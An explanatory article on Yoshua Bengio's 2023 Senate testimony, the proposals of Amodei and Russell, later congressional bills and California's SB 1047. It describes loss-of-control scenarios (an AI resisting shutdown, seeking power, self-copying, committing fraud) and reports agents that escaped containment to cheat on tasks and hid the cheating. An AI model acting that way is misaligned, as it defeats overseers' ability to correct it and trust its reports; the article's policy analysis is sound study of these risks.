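# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 US Senate testimony and support for California's SB 1047

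## Why did Yoshua Bengio testify to the US Senate in July 2023?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec. On 25 July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might match human abilities within a few years, and that no existing method could guarantee that people would keep control of it. A year later he backed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

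Bengio began working on artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, as a graduate student in the 1980s. This work grew into deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, and earned him the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Before the hearing, he had also helped conceive the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, contributed to the Global Partnership on AI, and sat on the Canadian government's advisory council, according to *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Most of his public warnings in those years concerned discrimination, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power.

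### What changed his mind

Bengio had encountered the argument about losing control of AI several years before he acted on it, when he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who would later testify beside him. Bengio recalled in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he followed Russell's reasoning but carried on as before because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. The systems in his own lab were too incompetent to feel like a threat, and he saw little use in designing safety mechanisms for machines nobody could yet describe.

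OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its fluency impressed him more than its mistakes. He concluded that the best systems had more or less passed the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, because a person could no longer easily tell them from a human in a text conversation. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning, and Bengio thought the company had probably achieved this mainly with more computing power and training. If so, the remaining gap in reasoning might close quickly too. His own group had also spent over two years on a method that might help close it. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. During those months he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

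Bengio's forecast for human-level AI, meaning systems at least comparable to people on most cognitive tasks, had shortened considerably. In June 2023, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* cut the range from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, which he called a 95% confidence interval. The August essay gave the same range with 90% confidence. In his Senate testimony, he gave a less precise estimate of a few years to a couple of decades, where he had once thought a few decades to a century. The percentages are one researcher's judgement and are not strong evidence. Bengio himself told the senators that research is impossible to predict.

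He was worried about the near end of the range. If human-level AI were five years away, he wrote, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need longer than that to prepare. He also didn't expect progress to stop at the human level. Following Hinton, he argued that computers can copy what they have learned to one another almost instantly, while human speech carries only about 39 bits per second. A machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore probably surpass it.

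Counted from the summer of 2023, the range of 5 to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, so as of December 2026 its earliest date is still ahead. Bengio feared that five years would be too few, and more than three have passed. The near end of the range now looks more plausible than the far end. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). An attack like that takes planning over many steps, which is close to the ability that Bengio thought the systems of 2023 lacked. Two months later, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

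### The hearing and the White House pledges

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law invited Bengio to testify. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Bengio appeared with Russell and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal says the purpose is to write "real laws, enforceable laws", and he warns against repeating the delay that had left social media unregulated.

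Blumenthal already had several measures in mind. One was licensing, which would require developers to get a government's permission before building, holding or releasing certain AI systems. Another was the third-party audit, in which an independent body checks a developer's safety work. He also listed limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and duties to disclose when AI is in use. Hawley talked more about workers, children and the power of a handful of large companies, and openly doubted whether the Senate would do anything. The two had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In June, Hawley had also published his own AI principles, which Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) summarised as a right to sue, data protection and a licensing regime.

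There was a fresh alternative to legislation on the table. On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, President Biden had brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments: safety promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises:

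- to test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from theft;
- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
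- to give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The protection of weights mattered to a dispute about publishing them, which continued throughout the hearing and the later fight in California. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify the model. Such models are now called "open-weight", though speakers in 2023 usually said "open source".

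Blumenthal praised the pledges and then called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Their text supports his criticism. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to give "significant attention" to biological weapons and to models that copy themselves, but no model has to pass any particular test. Promises about particular models covered only the next generation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which take very large computing resources to train). These had to be more powerful overall than any model then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

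That gap is much of the reason Bengio testified. On the day of the hearing, he called for regulation "beyond voluntary guidelines" in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate* and gave senators a list of measures. The case for those measures rests on an argument about how AI systems come to do harm.

### Goals as incomplete contracts

Bengio's argument starts with the distinction between a system's goals and its ability to achieve them. He compared this to a contract in which one company specifies the outcome it wants and another supplies the skill. The same skill can serve almost any goal, and making a system more competent does not by itself improve its goal. For example, a system that can summarise a report can also write disinformation if someone changes its instructions.

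Some researchers rejected this first step, arguing that intelligence can't be separated so neatly from goals. Bengio replied in the FAQ that AI researchers change systems' goals all the time. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the designer chooses the reward, and the system can end up with winning at Go as its only goal. He acknowledged that people are harder to reprogram, but said they also take on new goals from employers and armies.

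The second step is writing the goal. No contract can list every circumstance, so Company B can always find a way to comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and work on it won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. Bengio argued that giving a goal to an AI system is very much like drafting such a contract. The system optimises for what the designer specified, not for anything the designer forgot to mention. Misalignment is the resulting gap between what the system pursues and what its designers or users intended.

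Bengio granted that a highly intelligent machine might understand what people meant, but it could still act against their intent. Company B often understands the spirit of a contract and exploits the loophole anyway, because its incentives don't reward it for doing otherwise.

Bengio's examples from 2023 were modest: a chatbot that insults a user, and a vision system that recognises Black faces less reliably than others. The second is a rather weak illustration, since poor face recognition results from bad data and low competence at least as much as from a badly stated goal. His argument depends more on what happens as systems grow more capable. Designers usually discover a loophole only after a system has exploited it. They can fix a chatbot's rudeness the following week, but a single failure of a much more powerful system might do irreparable damage, and Bengio thought society "may only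 have a few chances" to get it right.

### Three routes to major harm

The first risk in Bengio's testimony is deliberate misuse, which he considered already possible. Software that helps design medicines can also help design chemical weapons. Non-experts had got GPT-4 to give advice on dangerous pathogens, and a tool called AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could turn a question-answering chatbot into a program that acts on the internet. In an extreme case, an autonomous system could order DNA from several suppliers and hire people to assemble a pathogen without telling them what they were making. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US advisory committee that met nine days after the hearing, Bengio (2023) put direct threats to elections and national security one to three years away.

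Bengio also warned that AI can cause harm even when nobody intends to misuse it. His everyday example was a loan algorithm that treats people of colour unfairly because its training data is biased against them. A graver risk is that military operators, who tend to follow a computer's recommendation, could be pushed towards a terrible decision in a nuclear crisis by a subtly misaligned system.

The route that drew the most scepticism was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. This can happen without the system hating humans or having a built-in instinct to survive. A system that is switched off can't achieve its goal, so one that plans well enough will tend to try to stay on, whatever the goal is. If a person then tries to turn it off, the two are in conflict. In the FAQ, Bengio added that the same logic favours gaining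 power and knowledge, since both help with nearly any goal.

Bengio said that unplugging a dangerous AI system might not work because software copies itself easily, the system might gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to notice, and people who depended on its services might resist. To show how code could cause physical harm, he asked senators to imagine a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account. It might copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, and pay people to run errands. He did not try to prove that any of this would happen, but argued that nobody could show it to be impossible if the system had superhuman ability. This argument puts a heavy burden on the developer and leaves open how likely the scenario is.

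The FAQ offers a way to think about likelihood. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
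- D: even so, existing defences protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. With 50% for each of A, B and C, and 80% for D, the result is 7.5%. If D is 99% instead, the result falls below 0.4%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 20 because one of them trusts society's defences more.

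By 2026 there was some evidence on the third route. In September, Bengio reported in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and altered their answers to hide the cheating. This closely fits the contract argument, because the agents pursued the measured result and ignored the purpose of the task. It supports the shutdown argument less directly, since he did not describe any agents resisting being turned off.

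### "Speculative" risks and the case for prudence

The three Turing laureates disagreed about how much was still missing from AI. Bengio told the Senate that all three had shortened their timelines. He said Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while LeCun and Bengio believed that researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning. Bengio added that his own research made him think a breakthrough on those parts could be close. The three also disagreed about the danger. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio described many debates with LeCun, whose views on some of these questions were "very different" from his.

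In the FAQ, Bengio described in his own words the main objections to planning for superhuman AI. The most common in 2023 was that the danger was speculative, because nobody had seen such a system and it was too early to plan for one. Other objections were that distant and poorly understood dangers deserved little weight, and that focusing on them might draw attention away from people whom biased systems were already hurting. Bengio admitted that he used to hold the first objection.

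Bengio answered by distinguishing "unlikely" from "uncertain". He argued that when a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study it and prepare. His example was from 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sided with Szilard on policy but accepted that scientists should not claim more than they can support. He saw no need to choose between addressing present and future harms, since audits and oversight would help with both, and nobody treats the droughts climate change is already causing as a reason to ignore future sea-level rise.

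This makes a strong case for research and for precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker one for burdensome restrictions, where the size of the probability matters and the restrictions themselves can do harm. One of the FAQ's imagined critics feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify mass surveillance, and Bengio agreed that this was a real danger to guard against.

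The charge of speculation has since lost some of its force. On 23 September 2026, the day of Bengio's speech, Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people "could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Executives who sell AI have reasons to make it sound powerful, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but he said that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. There are now documented cases of agents breaking rules and hiding it, though the irreversible catastrophe he warned of is still a forecast.

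## What did Bengio, Amodei and Russell ask Congress to do?

Bengio asked Congress to license the most capable AI systems, fund much more safety research, and prepare defences against systems that escape human control. Amodei mainly called for compulsory testing, and Russell for forcing dangerous systems off the market. None of the three thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough.

### Four factors that governments can influence

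In his written testimony, Bengio argued that an AI system can cause major harm only under certain conditions, and that governments can act on each of them. He grouped these conditions into four factors:

- **Access** is about who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what rules. Very few people may fly passenger jets, and licences could restrict access to the most capable AI in the same way.
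- **Misalignment** is a matter for testing, and independent audits could look for it before release.
- **Raw intellectual power** is how well a system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data. Governments could make developers register any system trained with more than a set amount of computing.
- **Scope of action** is how much a system can affect, either directly or through people. Governments could limit what it can do on the internet, for example.

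The advantage of this scheme is that it doesn't require solving misalignment first. A badly aligned system that controls a building's heating does far less damage than one that controls weapons. But the factors aren't independent. In Bengio's loss-of-control scenario, a very capable system widens its own scope, so limits on scope are least reliable for the systems he feared most.

### Regulation, research and countermeasures

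Bengio first asked for national and international regulation that could change as fast as the technology. He wanted compulsory standards, independent audits and criminal law to stop anyone from building or releasing dangerous systems, with more scrutiny than governments give to medicines, transport or nuclear power. He cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as an example of flexible law, which would set broad aims and let officials write and revise the details. He proposed that countries agree on minimum standards and use commercial barriers to press others to comply. He also called for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

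He told the senators the United States needed a single agency for AI. Congress could not write every rule in advance, he said, because nobody knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years. An agency could keep adjusting them, and it would give other countries one American body to deal with.

The second request was for far more research on safety and governance, with openly published results. At the hearing, Bengio said the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Russell had seen estimates that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI. Matching that would have cost about $120 billion a year. Russell said that no government agency could spend that much. Bengio's proposal relied partly on incentives for companies, but he did not say how the cost should be divided.

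Third, Bengio wanted countermeasures against rogue AI, since some people will break any rule. Several highly secure laboratories in different countries would develop them under multilateral oversight. Ideally, non-profits independent of governments would run the laboratories, so that neither profit nor national interest distorted the work. Having several laboratories would let researchers try different approaches, and would protect the effort if a participating government stopped being democratic. Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. Any agreement on safety rules would have to include China, but he wanted to develop the countermeasures with allies and keep some of the research secret.

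This is probably the hardest of Bengio's requests to carry out safely. He expected AI to help with the defensive work and warned that researchers might "create the problem that we're trying to solve". He proposed audits under internationally agreed rules, but secrecy would make it hard for anyone outside the participating governments to judge whether the audits worked.

### The hundredfold estimate

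Blumenthal asked whether such countermeasures were within human reach. Bengio answered that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing by "maybe a factor of 100". He said this figure came from his own calculations, but neither the hearing record nor his written testimony includes them.

A hundredfold reduction is a very demanding target. If people who ignore the rules account for 10% of the original risk, rules that worked perfectly on everyone else would reduce the total only tenfold. To reach a hundredfold, the rule-breakers' share could be at most 1%, unless regulation also made it harder for them to get dangerous systems. Bengio may have had that in mind, since several of his measures restrict access to models. Without the calculation, though, the figure shows how much he expected from regulation but is little help to Congress in choosing between rules.

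### Twelve specific measures

Bengio's written testimony ends with twelve measures that he thought governments could begin to enact while the larger programme took shape. They fall roughly under his four factors:

- **Access:** licences for companies and people working with highly capable systems; and limits on who can obtain the source code and trained models above a certain level of ability.
- **Misalignment:** ethics review boards in universities and companies; documentation of development and safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that auditors can check it; and strict requirements or bans for some advanced systems until there is clear evidence that they are safe.
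- **Intellectual power:** registration of systems trained above a computing threshold; and records of the size and scope of training data, to distinguish specialised systems from general ones.
- **Scope of action:** partly automated screening of dangerous requests; limits on what capable systems can do through the internet and other tools; labels on AI-generated content; identity checks for social media and email accounts; and closer monitoring of biotechnology companies' sensitive data and new organisms.

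Bengio did not propose a number for the computing threshold, and his proposed bans needed a tighter definition. He aimed them at highly advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, and gave reinforcement learning as an example. But in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) explained that the last stage of ChatGPT's training was a form of reinforcement learning, in which thousands of people ranked possible answers. Without that stage, Russell wrote, the chatbot would be prone to making racist remarks and helping with bioweapons. A badly drafted ban could therefore have removed one of the few safety methods then in use.

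The identity checks would affect the most people, including those who never use AI. Bengio wanted to restrict social media accounts to humans who had identified themselves, ideally in person, and compared this to the rules for banks. The checks would make it much harder for an AI system to run thousands of false accounts. They would also require users who depend on anonymity, such as dissidents, to trust a platform with their names. The only drawback Bengio mentioned at the hearing was that companies would find it harder to recruit users.

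### Licences and concentrated power

One objection to licensing is that it could entrench the leading companies if only approved organisations may hold powerful models. Hawley supported licences even though he distrusted those companies. In his opening statement, he described AI controlled by "one or two or three corporations" and governments as the true nightmare. He then questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company. Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

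Bengio had himself raised this problem in his written testimony. He proposed that a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations be obliged to spread the benefits, through public funding or a commitment to the global public good. This would help only if the public funding were large. Bengio put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, so a university with a licence but no computing budget would not be much of a counterweight to Google.

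Russell argued that licences need not be burdensome. He wrote that a restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. That reasonably answers worries about paperwork, but not the objection about power. Cities don't license restaurants to limit their number, whereas Bengio explicitly wanted to limit how many people and organisations had access to powerful AI. Blumenthal was concerned that an industry could capture its regulator and wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue companies directly, and the witnesses nodded.

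### The dispute over open-weight models

Licensed access would also restrict open-weight models. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA model, which Blumenthal said the company had released with little consideration of risk. He acknowledged that openness was valuable for research, but as an example of its dangers he cited people who had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual material without the consent of those depicted.

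Bengio was concerned that someone could download a finished model and adapt it to run a disinformation campaign for much less than the model cost to build. As an immediate fix, he proposed ending the release of large pretrained models. Only a few companies could make them at the time, so governments could still act.

The main objection to such limits is that they harm science, and Bengio took it seriously. He said he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. He wanted governments to define which systems were dangerous, update the definition as the technology changed, and require careful evaluation before release. He also repeated a question from Hinton, who asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software.

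The analogy depends on a point the two sides dispute. Outside scientists need access to models to find their faults, whereas nobody needs a bomb at home for research. Bengio himself told the senators that academics were a good check on companies because many had no commercial ties. They could apply for a licence under his scheme, which was open to individuals and organisations, but he did not explain how a small laboratory would qualify. His argument that publication can't be undone is stronger. Amodei explained that a company running its own model can monitor users, block them or change the model, but loses these options once the weights are public.

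Amodei's concern about open models was narrower than Bengio's. He considered small and medium ones acceptable and thought those released so far posed relatively limited risks, but he worried about how far larger models would advance in two or three years. Russell wanted a way to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it. He also suggested that developers who publish dangerous models should be liable, much as a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets would be. Nobody on the panel argued for unrestricted release, so the senators heard about its benefits mainly from people who wanted to limit it.

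### How the other witnesses differed

Each witness would have required developers to do more before release, but they had different ideas about what would make companies behave safely.

| | Bengio | Amodei | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Licences and independent audits | Mandatory safety tests, some by third parties | Licences and basic safety requirements |
| **Agency** | A single US agency | No preference | A new US agency |
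| **Money** | As much for safety as for capabilities | Funds for measuring risks | More public safety research |
| **Other priority** | Multilateral work on countermeasures | A secure chip supply chain | A right to know, a kill switch and forced recall |

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) compared advanced models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He said new models should have to pass tests during training and again before release. Although he ran an AI company, he acknowledged that tough standards might slow AI development substantially and said this might be necessary. He wanted public money for measurement because the science of testing was at an early stage, and a model might pass and still be dangerous. His written testimony suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement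 agency, oversee the work. At the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency, as long as it acted quickly.

Amodei first asked Congress to protect the AI supply chain, including chipmaking equipment, chips and trained models, from hostile states and criminals. He argued that this would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies. Reliance on chip production in Taiwan was a weak point in the plan. Amodei estimated that moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, and he expected some of the gravest risks sooner than that.

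Russell relied more on penalties after release. He wanted an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a kill switch that developers must activate if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers. Developers would have to withdraw any system that crossed certain lines until they could show that the violation would never happen again. Because a recall might put a company out of business, Russell expected the threat to redirect private money into safety, which would help with the funding problem Bengio's proposal did not solve.

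Russell's lines covered defamation of real people as well as help with biological weapons. Chatbots were already falsely accusing people of invented crimes, so the rule, applied literally, would probably have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023. Russell did not accept technical difficulty as an excuse, and wrote that if providers could not show their systems met safety criteria, "so be it". All three witnesses supported compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall models that had passed faulty tests.

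### Amodei's biology forecast

Amodei's most urgent warning was that AI might soon help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a bioweapon require specialist knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The study found that 2023 models could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards.

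He based this on extrapolation. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years. This wide range measures what goes into training a model and doesn't show how much better the model becomes at biology. Amodei gave the senators only a coarse summary of the study and offered private briefings on the details.

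Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions suggest that Amodei was right to expect a serious concern by 2025, but they don't establish that any model could supply every missing step. The absence of an attack would not refute the forecast, because the forecast was about what models could do without safeguards.

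### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 the two senators published a one-page outline for legislation, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Under it, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To get one, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue.

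Much of the framework matched the testimony. It included the licences and audits that Bengio wanted, export controls on chips and models in line with Amodei's concerns, and Russell's right to know when one is dealing with a machine. It left out Russell's forced recall and Bengio's two requests for research, which were safety funding on the scale of capabilities spending and a network of laboratories working on countermeasures.

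Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. At a follow-up hearing that September, he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation." In September 2024, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as only a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

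In September 2025, the senators proposed a different approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers could not release such a system, including as an open-weight model, without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model after an alarming report. This makes the bill considerably weaker than the licence proposed in 2023 or the tests Amodei had requested. The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, possibly including licences.

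Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had questioned the witnesses in 2023, became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in June (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation. That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, much as Bengio had in 2023.

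Another senator, Adam Schiff of California, brought licensing back to Congress with his MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill was one of three serious frontier AI proposals then before Congress. All three would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models.

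## What would SB 1047 have required, and why did Bengio support it?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan, test each model for its ability to cause mass casualties or very costly damage, and hire an outside auditor every year. Bengio supported it because it would have turned promises companies had already made into legal duties. The bill was much milder than what he had asked of Congress, and he told California's leaders it was the least they should do.

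Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9 the next day, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system met the definition.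 The bill was therefore about the next generation of models, like much of the White House pledge a year earlier.

From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state body, the Government Operations Agency, change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. This was a weakness because computing could become cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a developer would reach the two main thresholds at the same time. At a tenth of that price, it could use up to 10^27 operations for $100 million and stay outside the law. The law could then have missed the midsize company with a superhuman AI that Bengio imagined in his 2023 FAQ.

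### What counted as critical harm

The duties concerned only critical harm. The bill named three kinds and added other harms of comparable severity:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

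The last is the closest to Bengio's loss-of-control scenario, though it doesn't require that anyone has lost control. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have counted. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon would have counted.

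### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The bill required the protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

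Before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

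The bill would also have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from January 2026, and to send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior executive. Developers would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangerous models to the state, even if the company had broken no law. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model.

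The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. Fines for developers could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave maximum penalties of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the bill's final text those figures apply to auditors and cluster operators.

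Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 1047, it would have had to publish its protocol before training started. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, including after someone has modified the model to remove its safeguards. If the risk was still unreasonable, the company couldn't have released the model. If it skipped these tests and people were hurt as a result, the fine would have been at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages could have been far larger, since a critical harm can start at $500 million. They would probably have been the stronger deterrent.

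A second company spends $2 million fine-tuning that model to answer legal questions. Because this is below the $10 million threshold, the company has no duties as a developer. A third company trains its own model from scratch for $40 million and also has no duties, however dangerous the model is. The thresholds were based on size, which is easy to check in advance but only a rough guide to danger.

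### The August 2024 amendments

The bill that passed was weaker than the one Bengio first endorsed. Wiener announced the main changes in mid-August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended versions to 19 and 22 August. According to Calvin, the amendments removed:

- a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency;
- the penalty of perjury for false certifications, which had been the bill's only criminal penalty;
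- a duty to specify particular tests before training;
- an explicit mention of shutdown or deletion among the orders a court could make.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Developers could be fined only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could order a company to hire an auditor, but could not fine it merely for failing to do so. But the amendments also required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, and made the state's rules for auditors binding.

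Wiener told KQED that he accepted the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor during a large budget deficit, and that he would not have agreed to any that made it weak. The change from assurance to care did alter what a company would have to show. A company can't give much assurance about a model whose behaviour it doesn't fully understand, but it can show that it tested the model competently.

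The amendments also changed Amodei's view of the bill. He had asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023, but in June 2024 he thought the bill came too early, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). After the changes, Brice reported, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though the company was still wary of overly broad enforcement.

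### Bengio's letter and op-ed

Bengio had already supported the bill by July. On 7 August he, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, made the case at length in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". The four warned about AI-assisted weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and about AI agents that could act without human direction. They argued that companies had massive incentives to neglect precautions, and cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry supervise itself. They also wrote that AI systems that could cause catastrophes faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Russell had made a similar comparison with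 restaurants in 2023. Bengio told TIME by email that companies racing for market share would not solve these problems on their own.

His op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, appeared in Fortune on 15 August. It answered an article that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had published there nine days earlier. Bengio argued that with legal duties in place, a careful company would no longer lose out to a competitor that ignored its promises. He called the bill a "light touch" and hoped that "additional key amendments" would meet some of the industry's concerns. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the op-ed, so it is reasonable to read it as part of the campaign for the bill, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong. TIME reported that Li's start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was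 campaigning against the bill.

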